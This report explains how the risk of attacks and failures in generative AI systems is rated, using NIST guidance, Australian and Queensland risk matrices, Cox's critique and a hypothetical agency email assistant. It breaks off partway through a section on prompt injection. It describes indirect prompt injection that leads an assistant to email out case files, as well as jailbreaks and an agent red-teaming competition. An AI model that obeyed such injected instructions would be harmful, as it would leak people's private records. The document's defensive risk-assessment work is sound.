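# Assessing the security and resilience of generative AI systems: how the consequence and likelihood of attack and failure are rated

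## What security and resilience mean for a generative AI system, and how risk is rated

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code or actions in response to a request. Many organisations now use it in their daily work to summarise documents, answer letters from the public and run agents that act through tools such as email or a database. Anyone who runs such a system has to judge how likely an attack or failure is and how much harm it would cause. In most official guidance, rating a risk means making these two judgements. Managers use the rating to decide whether to launch a system and how much to spend on protecting it.

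Most methods for rating risk predate generative AI. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards and guidelines, is largely responsible for adapting them to AI. The best-known result is its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide to all kinds of AI. In July 2024, NIST added a companion on generative AI, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). It is usually called by its subtitle, the Generative AI Profile, or its number, AI 600-1.

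### The layers of a system

The model at the centre of a generative AI system is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training the model on data. The model is always used as part of a larger system. An application feeds it input and acts on its output, servers run it, and outside companies supply many of the pieces. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a NIST draft (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), also covers the supply chain and the other systems and data on which the AI relies. Dividing the system into five layers is enough to rate its risk.

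| Layer | What it includes | An attack here | A failure with no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Weights, including the effects of safety training | A user gets forbidden output; a thief copies the weights | The model gives a false answer with great confidence |
| Application | Instructions, filters, tools and permissions around the model | Text in an incoming document steers the tools | A bug sends a reply to the wrong person |
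| Data | Training data, and records the system looks up in use | Someone plants false or malicious records | Records are missing or out of date |
| Infrastructure | Servers, networks, chips, user accounts | An intruder steals a password, or floods the service with traffic | A bad configuration change takes the servers down |
| Suppliers | Providers of hosted models, data sets and software libraries | Someone tampers with a component before delivery | The provider has an outage, or withdraws a model |

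The events in the last two columns often lead to the same harm. For example, a flood of hostile traffic and a bad configuration change both leave users without service. But their likelihood has to be estimated differently, because faults tend to have a base rate that can be found from records, while attackers choose when to act and change methods when a defence works.

Suppliers need their own layer because so many organisations share them. NIST's Generative AI Profile notes that large models are difficult to train, so a small number of them are heavily reused, and that problems may be hard to trace to one source when there are many outside components. It also warns that repeated use of the same model can produce correlated failures, in which otherwise unconnected organisations fail together.

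Weaknesses in a generative AI system are also harder to repair. A programmer can usually fix a bug in ordinary software, but Megas and colleagues point out that some weaknesses are inherent in an AI model or its training data. The owner may have to accept such a weakness and limit the damage at another layer.

### An example: an agency's email assistant

A hypothetical case makes the ratings easier to follow. In it, a public agency that handles applications from the public gives its staff an assistant built on a generative model.

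- It can read incoming email with its attachments, and the agency's case files, which hold personal details.
- It can draft replies and send them. It can't change a case file, decide an application or pay anyone.
- It depends on the company that hosts the model, on the suppliers of the agency's email and case-file software, and on staff who notice when something looks wrong.

The agency starts with baseline controls: staff log in with their own accounts, the model provider applies its usual safeguards, and the system keeps a log of what it sends. Staff may review a draft, but the assistant can send routine replies without review.

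This is a fairly ordinary design. Megas and colleagues list filtering, summarising and writing emails among the uses their draft covers. The assistant is interesting to rate because the same system reads text from strangers, holds private information and can send things out.

### Security and resilience

Computer security traditionally rests on three properties. Confidentiality means only people with permission can see information, and a leaked case file breaches it. Integrity means information and the system's behaviour stay free of unauthorised change, and a tampered reply violates it. Availability means the system works when people need it, and it is lost if the assistant is down for a day.

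NIST's 2023 framework calls an AI system secure if it can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. This definition doesn't quite fit generative AI, because confidentiality can fail even when each step is authorised. Suppose a stranger sends an agency an email with hidden instructions, and the agency's AI assistant responds by emailing out somebody else's file. The stranger never logged in to anything, and the assistant had permission to open the message, read the file and send mail. Access controls still help, because they determine how many files the assistant can reach, but they can't be the only defence.

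Resilience concerns what happens after something goes wrong. NIST describes a resilient system as one that can withstand unexpected events or changes, or can keep functioning and "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary". It also gives a shorter definition, the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event. The first definition emphasises continued operation and the second emphasises recovery, and an organisation can be good at one without being good at the other.

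NIST writes that security "includes resilience" while calling the two distinct, which is confusing on a first reading. Many events that test resilience, such as a botched update, involve no attacker, so it is clearer to define security as the protection of confidentiality, integrity and availability against deliberate attack, and resilience as the ability to keep working, or to fail safely and return to normal, after an attack or a fault.

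The agency could easily do well on security and badly on resilience, or the reverse. With strict permissions and a single model provider, it might keep every file private and still have no way to answer the public during an outage. Or it might have staff ready to take over within minutes but an assistant that leaks private files. NIST defines a related idea, reliability, using an international standard: the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. Reliability therefore affects how often the assistant breaks down, while resilience affects how much harm a breakdown does.

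### Four kinds of attack

Four terms come up constantly in writing about attacks on these systems.

- Prompt injection is the use of instructions hidden in content that a model reads, which make it act against its user's or operator's wishes.
- A jailbreak is input by which a user gets a model to produce what its safeguards should refuse.
- Data poisoning is tampering with training or reference data to change a model's behaviour.
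- Model theft is the copying of a model's weights without permission, or the building of a working imitation from its answers.

NIST's Generative AI Profile uses "prompt injection" more broadly, to include both "direct" injection, where an attacker types malicious prompts into a system, and "indirect" injection, where the instructions are planted in material the system is likely to retrieve. The narrower definition above matches the indirect kind. Separating it from jailbreaking is useful because the user is the attacker in a jailbreak but typically a victim in a prompt injection. The attacker in a prompt injection can be anyone able to get text in front of the model, which for the agency's assistant means anyone with an email account.

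Press accounts can blur the boundaries between types of attack. In March 2025 NIST published finalised guidelines on attacks against AI. Nextgov's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) reports that they sort attacks on generative models into supply chain attacks, direct prompting and indirect prompt injection, but it describes prompting attacks as a way to put harmful data into a model's "learning pool". That description is closer to data poisoning, because a prompt injection works through the input when the model is used and doesn't require any change to the training data. The distinction matters for rating consequence, since poisoned training data can affect everyone who uses the model until someone finds the problem and replaces the model, while an injected instruction usually affects only the systems that read it.

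### Probability, consequence and the scales that stand in for them

NIST defines risk as a composite measure of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. Likelihood is how probable or frequent the event is over a stated period. Consequence, which many frameworks call impact, is how severe the harm is if the event happens. NIST counts harm to individuals, communities, society and the environment as well as to organisations, so the agency would have to consider harm to the people whose files leak as well as its own legal costs.

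NIST adapted this definition of risk from ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general standard on managing risk, which allows for good consequences as well as bad ones. ISO/IEC 27005 gives guidance on managing information security risk, and NIST's Special Publication 800-30 is a guide to assessing risk in information systems. Both also treat risk as a combination of likelihood and consequence.

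NIST says only that risk is a function of likelihood and harm, without saying which function. The simplest choice is to multiply:

*R = p × C*

The expected loss per year is *R* = *p* × *C*, where *p* is the probability of the event in a year and *C* is the loss if it happens. A hypothetical leak with a 5% chance of happening in a year and a cost of $2 million has an expected loss of $100,000 a year. The probability depends on the period it covers. If each year's chance is independent of the others, a 5% annual chance becomes 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, over five years.

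Few organisations know *p* or *C* for an AI system with any confidence, so they usually use an ordinal scale instead, which ranks levels without fixing the distance between them. For example, "likely" ranks above "possible", but the scale doesn't define by how much. A risk matrix, which combines a likelihood level and a consequence level into a rating, typically uses ordinal scales.

Numbering the levels from 1 to 5 doesn't change what they are, but it tempts people to do arithmetic with them. If they multiply the labels, a risk with likelihood 2 and consequence 4 scores 8, the same as a risk with likelihood 4 and consequence 2. But likelihood 2 might mean once in ten years and likelihood 4 twice a year, while consequence 2 might mean a loss of $20,000 and consequence 4 a loss of $5 million. The first risk would then cost an average of $500,000 a year, more than twelve times the second's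 $40,000.

Assessors also rate the same risk before and after the organisation adds new controls. The first rating is the inherent risk, which reflects only the existing baseline controls, and the second is the residual risk. Some organisations use "inherent" for a system with no controls at all, so two organisations' ratings may not be comparable. If the agency made a member of staff approve every reply, that should lower the likelihood that a harmful email goes out, but it would not reduce the risk from an outage at the model provider. NIST, which uses the ISO's definition of residual risk, adds that this risk directly affects users and other people, and that documenting it helps to warn them.

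According to NIST, AI risks are hard to measure because experts haven't agreed on reliable metrics, laboratory results may differ from what happens in real use, and a supplier may measure risk differently from its customer or decline to explain its measures. NIST adds that being unable to measure a risk properly does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

After rating a risk, an organisation still has to decide what to do about it. NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance, which is the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear in pursuit of its goals, so two agencies with identical assistants and ratings could reasonably make different decisions. However, NIST does say that where a system presents unacceptable risk, for example because severe harm is already occurring, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk.

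### What the Generative AI Profile adds

The Generative AI Profile lists information security as one of twelve categories of risk that generative AI creates or makes worse. In this category, NIST includes both the risk that generative AI could make attacks on other systems easier, by helping people find weaknesses or write malicious code, and the risk that it is a new target itself, open to prompt injection and data poisoning. The rating of a system like the agency's assistant mainly concerns attacks on the system itself. NIST noted in 2024 that researchers had already shown that indirect prompt injection could steal proprietary data and run malicious code remotely.

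An assessor who reads only NIST's information security category will miss jailbreaking, which NIST discusses under dangerous, violent or hateful content, and weak links among suppliers, which it puts under a separate category for the value chain. They will also miss model theft, which appears much later in a list of threats whose likelihood and magnitude an organisation should assess.

NIST's advice on making that assessment is sensible but rather general. It recommends drawing on the system's expected use, experience with similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. It also suggests red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and warns against extrapolating from narrow or anecdotal tests. An organisation that cannot measure a risk should record the risk and explain why it cannot be measured. For resilience, NIST advises rehearsing the response to failures in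 third-party systems and testing fallbacks, such as doing the work by hand.

The Profile sets no levels of likelihood or consequence, no thresholds and no scoring formula, and NIST leaves organisations free to tailor their measurements. Its coverage is also uneven. Of the nine actions it suggests for evaluating security and resilience, three concern the provenance or authenticity of content, including a survey of whether users find the output authentic. These three are little help to an agency worried about its case files. They reflect the priorities of the working group behind the document, which had provenance as one of its four main topics.

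NIST has supplemented the Profile since 2024 but has not replaced it. In June 2026, NIST's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still listed the July 2024 edition and no later one, and carried a notice that the agency was revising the 2023 framework. The AI Resource Center's page of the same title carried the same notice in August.

The supplements deal with security more directly. They include the March 2025 guidelines on attacks and a December 2025 draft by Megas and colleagues, which arranges advice on AI under the headings of NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework. The draft proposes priorities among defensive outcomes but does not rate the risk of a particular system. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned a fuller public draft for later in the year. According to the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the agency was still reviewing comments in June. NIST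 is also developing "overlays", which are versions of its standard catalogue of security controls tailored to AI. One is for organisations that adapt or use generative AI, and others are for agents.

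## How government frameworks rate security risk with a matrix

NIST leaves organisations to choose their own levels of likelihood and consequence, but the Australian Government sets them for its agencies in an AI impact assessment tool built around a risk matrix. The tool is a good worked example because it describes every consequence level and has fixed rules for combining the results.

The Digital Transformation Agency, the federal body responsible for the tool, published an updated policy on government use of AI on 1 December 2025. The policy requires an impact assessment for AI uses within its scope, and agencies have until 15 December 2026 to comply. According to Australian Government Architecture's *AI impact assessment tool*, a reference page for agencies, the requirement applies to "non-corporate Commonwealth entities", which are departments and other bodies that are legally part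 of the federal government.

The scope is wide because a system needs to meet only one of the five criteria in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025). The example agency's email assistant meets at least three: it uses personal data, its replies can significantly affect members of the public without human review, and its misuse or failure could do more than insignificant harm.

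### Eight risks and five levels of consequence

An assessing officer first describes the system and its purpose, then rates eight kinds of risk:

- reduced access to government services
- unfair discrimination
- stereotyping
- harm to people, businesses or the environment
- loss of privacy
- security concerns arising from the data
- security concerns arising from the system itself
- damage to public confidence in government.

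For each one, the officer picks a consequence level and a likelihood level and looks up the pair in a matrix, which gives a rating of Low, Medium or High. An approving officer then reviews the result.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Inherent risk assessment* rates inherent risk, meaning the risk before any new controls. The agency's *Threshold assessment*, part of an earlier draft of the tool, required officers to account for any mitigations and treatments when choosing a rating, which made it closer to a residual rating. An unchanged system could therefore score Medium on the draft and High on the current tool.

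The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table* describes the five levels of consequence for each risk. These are its two security rows, shortened, next to the row on access to services.

| Level | Security: the data | Security: the system | Access to services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | A lapse with no misuse of sensitive data | A bug that staff fix promptly, with no effect on overall security | Brief inconvenience but no real barrier |
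| Minor | Unauthorised access to a small number of records, with minimal impact | An attacker exploits a weakness in a limited way | Some people have short-term difficulty |
| Moderate | A breach of a moderate volume of sensitive data | A built-in feature allows unintended access or leaks in a contained part of the system | Considerable difficulty for a modest number of users |
| Major | Extensive unauthorised access, with considerable public distress | Design flaws lead to major breaches and badly damage the system's integrity | Extensive problems and ongoing delays, possibly in essential services |
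| Severe | Exposure of a vast amount of data, with severe implications for national security, public safety and privacy | Widespread breaches that endanger national security or public safety | Most users affected, and essential services out of reach for extended periods |

The security levels depend mainly on how much data gets out, but the table doesn't define "small", "moderate", "extensive" or "vast" in numbers. An agency with 3,000 case files and one with 3 million could reasonably set very different thresholds. Volume is also a poor guide to some harms. If the assistant sent an applicant's new address to a violent former partner, only one record would leak, but the impact would not be minimal. None of the five levels in the data row fits that event very well, so the officer would have to rate it under harm to individuals.

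Many of the descriptions also include a particular response to the incident. A Minor data breach, for example, is described as one where immediate action secures the breach and the agency notifies the people affected. A small breach that goes unnoticed for six months therefore has no obvious level. To choose one, the officer has to guess how detection and recovery will go, and that guess can easily go unrecorded.

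The two security rows cover confidentiality well and integrity to some extent, but none of their ten descriptions mentions a loss of service. An outage belongs mainly in the row on access to services, although the rows on harm and public confidence could also cover some of its effects. If someone floods the assistant with traffic until it stops working, the officer has to record the attack as an accessibility problem, even though availability is one of the three traditional properties of security.

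This placement shouldn't change the overall rating, since every row counts equally, but it could well change who looks at the risk. If an agency sends the security rows to its security team and the accessibility row to its service designers, both teams may overlook a deliberate outage.

### The likelihood levels and the matrix

The guidance refers officers to two tables in the assessment form for the likelihood levels and the matrix. This report uses versions from earlier pages on the government's website, so anyone making a real rating should check them against the current form.

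The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence rating advice* attaches a range of probabilities to each likelihood level:

- Rare: less than 5%
- Unlikely: 5–30%
- Possible: 31–60%
- Likely: 61–90%
- Almost certain: 91% and above.

The descriptions beside these ranges mostly refer to whether the risk will occur within "the foreseeable future", without fixing a period. This is a serious gap because the probability of an event grows with the period. An event with an independent 10% chance each year is Unlikely over one year, Possible over five (about 41%) and Likely over ten (about 65%). Two officers who agree about the system could therefore choose different levels because they assume different periods.

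The matrix comes from the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI*. L means Low, M means Medium and H means High.

| Likelihood | Insignificant | Minor | Moderate | Major | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | M | M | H | H | H |
| Likely | M | M | M | H | H |
| Possible | L | M | M | H | H |
| Unlikely | L | L | M | M | H |
| Rare | L | L | L | M | M |

Of the 25 cells, 6 are Low, 11 are Medium and 8 are High. The Major and Severe columns have no Low cells, so an event with either consequence is rated at least Medium, however improbable it is. The top two rows have no Low cells either, which has an odd result if taken literally. A harmless software bug that staff fix promptly is an Insignificant event, but the matrix rates it Medium because such a bug is almost certain to occur over any reasonable period in a system of any complexity.

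An officer can avoid that result by rating a different event. Each category covers many events, from frequent small ones to rare large ones, but the officer records only one likelihood and one consequence for "the risk". The instructions don't specify which event to rate. The safest approach is to rate several events in each category and keep the highest result.

### Two rules that push ratings up

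The Digital Transformation Agency tells officers to choose the higher rating when a rating is uncertain or disputed. It also requires them to use the highest rating in any category as the overall rating, so seven Lows and one High give an overall rating of High.

Both rules favour caution, and their effects compound. Suppose a system deserves a Low in all eight categories, and an assessor has a 10% chance of rating each one too high. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one rating above Low is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. With two such assessors and the higher rating taken for each category, it rises to 1 − 0.81⁸, or about 81%. Real assessors' mistakes aren't independent, and they sometimes rate too low, but a harmless system could quite easily end up with a Medium.

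That is probably acceptable when a false alarm only leads to more paperwork. If all eight ratings are Low, the assessing officer can recommend ending the assessment there. If any rating is Medium or High, the officer has to complete the full assessment, change the system's scope or function until every rating is Low, or abandon the project. The Digital Transformation Agency says an overall rating of High also brings additional requirements under the AI policy.

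Taking the highest rating loses information. A system with eight Mediums gets the same overall rating as one with a single Medium and seven Lows, even though it has many more ways to go wrong. Anyone comparing systems needs to look at the eight separate ratings as well.

### Rating the email assistant

In this example, the agency sets the period at three years and considers the assistant with only its baseline controls. The levels below are illustrative judgements, and real ones would need supporting evidence.

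| Risk | Event the agency rates | Likelihood | Consequence | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to services | The model provider has an outage and replies run late | Almost certain | Minor | Medium |
| Discrimination | People who write in imperfect English get worse replies | Possible | Minor | Medium |
| Stereotyping | A reply contains a demeaning generalisation | Unlikely | Minor | Low |
| Harm | A false answer causes an applicant to miss a deadline | Likely | Minor | Medium |
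| Privacy | A prompt injection makes the assistant email out many case files | Unlikely or Possible | Moderate | Medium |
| Security: the data | The same leak | Unlikely or Possible | Major | Medium or High |
| Security: the system | An outsider's email steers the assistant's tools | Likely | Moderate | Medium |
| Public confidence | The press reports the leak | Unlikely or Possible | Moderate | Medium |

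The agency's two assessors disagree about how likely the leak is. One thinks it is Unlikely because an attacker would need to know something about how the assistant works, while the other thinks it is Possible because anyone can send the assistant an email. The disagreement doesn't affect the ratings for privacy and public confidence, where the consequence is Moderate and the risk is Medium at either likelihood. It does affect the rating for data security, where the consequence is Major and the risk is Medium if the leak is Unlikely but High if it is Possible. The agency has to use the High rating, which then becomes the assistant's overall rating.

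So the overall rating depends on whether the chance of a leak is above or below about 30%, but the agency is unlikely to have evidence good enough to tell 25% from 35%. The Digital Transformation Agency asks officers to document the key assumptions or evidence behind a rating, but its instructions for this step don't set out what evidence would justify a particular level.

The leak is also rated Major for data security but only Moderate for privacy. In the security row, a Major rating requires extensive unauthorised access, which a leak of many case files would involve. In the privacy row, it requires a breach that affects "a large segment of the population", and this agency's applicants are a small segment. An assessor who read either row more loosely could give the leak the same rating for both.

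The agency has two main ways to reduce the risk of a leak, but only the second can bring the rating down to Low. Requiring a member of staff to approve every reply should make a leak less likely, but a Major consequence is still rated Medium when the likelihood is Rare. If the assistant could open only the case file for the email it is answering, a leak would expose a small number of records. The consequence would then be Minor if the impact on those people was also small, and with an Unlikely likelihood, the rating would be Low. The agency would do well to make both changes.

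Reducing an event's likelihood doesn't change its rating if it stays within the same likelihood level. A control that cut the chance of the leak from 28% to 6% would remove nearly four-fifths of the expected harm, but the leak would still be rated Unlikely.

It isn't always clear whether such changes belong in the inherent rating. If the agency redesigns the assistant so that it can only produce drafts, it has changed the system's function and can restart the rating for the new version. If it keeps the sending function and adds an approval step, it has arguably added a control, which should affect only the residual risk. The two changes may have almost the same practical effect, so agencies that want a lower inherent rating have a reason to describe their controls as part of the design.

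Even with both changes, the assistant would still be rated Medium overall, because an outage at the model provider is almost certain at some point and every cell in the "almost certain" row is at least Medium. The agency would therefore have to do the full assessment. That is reasonable for a system that reads private files and writes to the public, though it is slightly odd that a routine outage is enough to require it.

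### How other governments differ

Queensland separates identifying AI risks from rating them. The Queensland Government's *Foundational AI risk assessment* (FAIRA) is a communication tool that helps agencies identify risks specific to AI. Its results feed into assessments the agency already does, such as privacy impact assessments, and it doesn't replace existing processes for managing technology risk. Under FAIRA, agencies should also tell decision makers about gaps in their knowledge. This is useful for generative AI because assessors often won't know how likely an attack is.

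The Queensland Government's *Foundational artificial intelligence risk assessment-LITE* (2026), a shorter version released in August 2026, is for low-risk systems, including trials and proofs of concept. The first part checks whether the short form suits the system, and the second helps the user explain why the proposed use is beneficial, low-risk and properly managed. Agencies don't have to use it.

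The Queensland Government offers its agencies the *ICT Risk matrix*, a general matrix for technology projects and systems, as a reference. Unlike the Australian matrix, it attaches an action to each rating. For a Rare event, a Low rating means accepting the risk under routine management, a Medium rating means assigning specific responsibility and treatment, and a High rating means a quarterly review by senior management.

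The two matrices also differ on a Rare event with the worst level of consequence, which is High in Queensland's matrix and Medium in the Australian one. If the example agency gave a leak of all its case files those ratings, its senior managers would have to review the risk every quarter under Queensland's matrix. Under the Australian matrix, that risk alone wouldn't trigger the extra requirements for High-risk systems.

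New South Wales has moved further away from asking officials to choose risk levels. Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework* describes a mandatory tool in which an agency answers questions about its AI system, and the answers determine the risk level and required safeguards. iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"* reports that the latest version of the tool replaces "lengthy, subjective self-assessments", automatically determines how much oversight a system needs, and could cut evaluation time from days to under half an hour.

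Fixed questions should make ratings more consistent. Two people are much more likely to agree on whether an assistant can send email without review than on whether a leak is Unlikely or Possible. But the people who design the questionnaire now have to judge how much each answer should count, and if they underestimate prompt injection, every agency in the state will too. Combinations of abilities are also hard to rate with a questionnaire. Each of the example assistant's abilities is fairly ordinary, and the danger comes from having all of them together.

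California's Department of Technology issues state bodies a form, SIMM 5305-F, that covers only generative AI, whereas the Australian tool covers every kind of AI.

### Evidence of use in practice

There is little public evidence about how well any of these assessments work. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *About the AI impact assessment tool*, 21 agencies piloted the earlier draft between September and November 2024, and their feedback shaped the current version. The agencies volunteered, so they may have been more interested in AI risk than most. Three months is long enough to find out whether officials understand the form, but far too short to find out whether the systems they rated High went on to have more incidents than the ones they rated Low.

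The answer will not come soon, because the deadline for compulsory assessments is still two months away, although the government has encouraged agencies to start earlier. New South Wales's half-hour figure describes only how quickly officials could complete the form, not whether their ratings were correct.

A government AI system can also be in routine use before anyone has finished assessing its risks. In 2025 the Queensland Audit Office examined how the state's transport department managed the ethical risks of two AI systems: roadside cameras that detect drivers using phones or not wearing seatbelts, and QChat, a general-purpose assistant for staff. It found that the department had taken some steps but had not yet done a full ethical risk assessment. The audit was about ethics and covered one department, so it is only limited evidence about the security of government AI in general.

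### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

A more basic problem is that a risk matrix can put risks in the wrong order, even when officials fill it in carefully. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed this in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) by comparing the ratings in a matrix with the product of likelihood and consequence.

His argument is easiest to see with a very small matrix. Let likelihood *p* and consequence *c* both run from 0 to 1, and cut each scale at 0.5. A risk is Low if both values are at or below 0.5, High if both are above it, and Medium if only one is. Now suppose that the worse an event is, the less likely it is, so that every risk the organisation faces lies on the line

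*p* = 0.75 − *c*

The size of each risk is then

*R* = *p* × *c* = *c*(0.75 − *c*)

A risk on this line is Low when *c* is between 0.25 and 0.5, because *p* is then also between 0.25 and 0.5. In that range *R* is at least 0.125 and peaks at about 0.141, when *c* is 0.375. Everywhere else on the line, one value is above 0.5 and the other is below 0.25, so the risk is Medium, and *R* is less than 0.125.

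Every Medium risk is therefore smaller than every Low one. For example, a risk with *c* = 0.4 and *p* = 0.35 is rated Low and has a product of 0.14, while a risk with *c* = 0.7 and *p* = 0.05 is rated Medium and has a product of 0.035, a quarter as large. A manager who dealt with the Medium risks first would always put smaller risks ahead of larger ones. Picking at random would do better, which is why Cox called matrices potentially "worse than useless" in such cases.

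The line is an extreme case, since real risks don't all fall along it. But it is very plausible that small events are common and large ones rare for generative AI. For example, an assistant is much more likely to send one reply to the wrong person than to leak every file in the agency.

Cox also worked out conditions that a matrix must meet to avoid the worst mistakes. His minimum requirement is that every risk in the top category should be larger than every risk in the bottom category. A High cell therefore can't share an edge with a Low cell, because two risks close to the edge, one on each side, can have almost the same likelihood and consequence, and the one rated High can be smaller than the one rated Low. If the scales start at zero, no High cell can be in the bottom row or the left-hand column either, because those cells include risks whose likelihood or consequence is practically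 nil.

The Australian matrix passes both tests. Its Low and High cells never touch, even at a corner, so a small change in likelihood or consequence can't turn a Low into a High. Its bottom row and left-hand column contain only Lows and Mediums. Queensland's general matrix fails because it rates a Rare event with a Critical consequence as High. If Rare includes probabilities close to zero, some events in that cell have a smaller expected loss than events the matrix rates Low.

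A matrix can pass the tests on adjacent cells and still fail the minimum requirement, which depends on where the levels begin and end. If both Australian scales ran from 0 to 1 in five equal steps, the largest possible product for a Low rating and the smallest for a High rating would both be 0.16, so the matrix would just meet the requirement.

The published likelihood levels aren't equal steps, though. With the government's probabilities and equal steps for consequence, the largest risk rated Low has a product (likelihood times consequence) of 0.12, for example from a 30% likelihood and a consequence at the top of the Minor level (0.4). The smallest risk rated High has a product of 0.04, from a 5% likelihood and a consequence at the bottom of the Severe level (0.8). On these scales, the matrix can rate one risk Low and another High even though the first is three times as large.

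Cox also set a stricter condition, that cells containing risks of similar size should have the same rating. To meet it, a matrix would have to rate every cell in the bottom row and the left-hand column Low. The Australian matrix rates four of those cells Medium. Two of the four are for Rare events with Major or Severe consequences, and few governments would want to rate a potential national security disaster Low.

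He also found that typical matrices lack resolution and can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. The Australian matrix has only three ratings, and nearly half its cells are Medium, so most of the risks in the email assistant's table are tied and the ratings don't show which to fix first.

### What can be said for matrices

The defence that a matrix is only a first screen works fairly well for the Australian tool. The threshold stage is mainly used to decide whether a system can skip the full assessment, and systems rated Medium or High cannot. Confusing a Medium with a High still matters, because the extra requirements apply only to an overall High, but the system gets a full assessment either way. Major and Severe consequences are never rated Low, so an official who badly underestimates the likelihood of a large leak will still have to do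 the full assessment. Underestimating the consequence is more dangerous, because an official who believes the assistant can reach only a few files, when it can reach all of them, could rate the leak Low and skip the full assessment.

The same defence is much weaker if managers use the ratings to divide up a security budget. They would then need to know how much larger one risk is than another, and they can't learn that from a matrix.

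Better scales would help too. The calculation above assumed that the levels of consequence rise in equal steps, but losses from security failures can range from trivial to enormous. A logarithmic scale, on which each level covers losses ten times larger than the one before, is more realistic. The government doesn't attach money to its levels, but on a hypothetical scale, Insignificant could mean a loss of up to $10,000, Minor up to $100,000, Moderate up to $1 million, Major up to $10 million, and Severe anything more. With the government's likelihood levels, the largest expected loss rated Low would then be about $50,000, from an event with just under a 5% chance of costing $1 million. The smallest rated High would be about $91,000, from a 91% chance of losing $100,000. Every expected loss rated High would be larger than every one rated Low, so the matrix would meet Cox's minimum requirement.

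Logarithms work well here because they turn multiplication into addition:

log(*p* × *C*) = log *p* + log *C*

If each step on both scales multiplies the value by the same factor, risks of equal size lie along straight diagonals, and a matrix with diagonal bands of ratings can follow them closely. The Australian matrix has roughly diagonal bands, but its likelihood scale isn't logarithmic. It has three levels for probabilities between 31% and 100% and only one for everything below 5%. A one-in-25 chance of a catastrophic leak and a one-in-100,000 chance are therefore both rated Rare. When the consequence is severe, the scale needs more levels for low probabilities.

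Even with different scales, a risk rated Medium can have a much larger expected loss than one rated High. With the same hypothetical amounts, a 25% chance of losing $8 million is Unlikely and Major, which makes it Medium. Its expected loss is $2 million, more than 17 times the $114,000 expected from a 95% chance of losing $120,000, which is High because it is Almost certain and Moderate.

Defenders of matrices can also question Cox's choice to judge them against expected loss. A government may have good reasons to worry more about one loss of $10 million than about a hundred losses of $100,000, because the single large loss might close a service or end public trust in it. Queensland's High rating for a Rare and Critical event looks like an error if only expected loss matters, but it looks like a sensible precaution if senior managers want to know about anything that could be catastrophic.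 However, a reader who sees only the High rating can't tell whether the assessor thinks the event is likely or considers its consequences unacceptable.

Written reasons are the best remedy for that. The pilot version of the tool asked for a rationale of no more than 200 words for each risk, and the current version asks for a clear and concise explanation. For the email assistant's data security rating, a good explanation would record, in far fewer than 200 words, that the agency rated a leak of many case files over three years, that anyone with an email account could attempt it, that nobody had yet tested the assistant against prompt injection, and that one of the two assessors would have chosen Medium. The approving officer, who would otherwise see only a rating of "High", could then ask for a test, or for a limit on which files the assistant can open, before accepting the rating.

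## Attacks through prompts and content, and how their likelihood is measured

The agency's two assessors had no evidence for choosing between Unlikely and Possible when they rated a leak through the email assistant. Some relevant evidence does exist from developers and security firms, which regularly test models against prompt injection and jailbreaks. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts or attack goals that succeed in a test. But a success rate isn't a probability per year, and two success rates often measure different things.

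### Why models confuse instructions with data

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, one of its technical directors. The analysis compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a much older attack on databases in which an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs part of it as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. SQL injection is now rare in websites.

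A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside text, such as a stranger's email, as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It repeatedly predicts the next token. Training can make a model tend to follow the developer's instructions, but nothing in the software enforces this. Researchers are trying to detect injected instructions, mark outside text as data, and train models to ignore commands inside it. David C argues that these methods impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one, so prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way SQL injection was.

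In its analysis, the NCSC calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with special permissions that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. The idea is useful for rating consequence because the worst outcome is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. For the email assistant, that means opening case files and sending messages in the agency's name. If the agency used the same model only to summarise public documents, an injection might succeed just as often, but the worst result would be a bad summary.

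The chance that an injection works therefore depends heavily on the model, while the consequence depends mostly on permissions, which the agency controls. David C recommends that a model have only a person's privileges while it processes text from that person. The email assistant would then be able to open only the applicant's own file, which could lower the leak's rating to Low in the Australian matrix.

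Jailbreaks exploit a similar weakness, but they matter less for this assistant. Its users are staff who can already read the case files, so a jailbreak gives them little they didn't have. A public chatbot is different because anyone can attempt a jailbreak.

### What an attack success rate counts

The formula is very simple:

*attack success rate = successes ÷ trials*

It is difficult to measure how likely an attack is to succeed because a tester has to decide what counts as a trial, who judges success, and how many attempts the attacker gets.

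*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at the security firm Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, shows how much these choices matter. It describes a public competition in March and April 2025 in which almost 2,000 people tried to make AI agents break their rules. The organisers built 44 scenarios, including a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and ran them on 22 leading models with simulated tools. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking. They competed for $171,800 in prizes, awarded for how many attacks succeeded and how quickly.

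They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 succeeded. This one competition produced three very different success rates:

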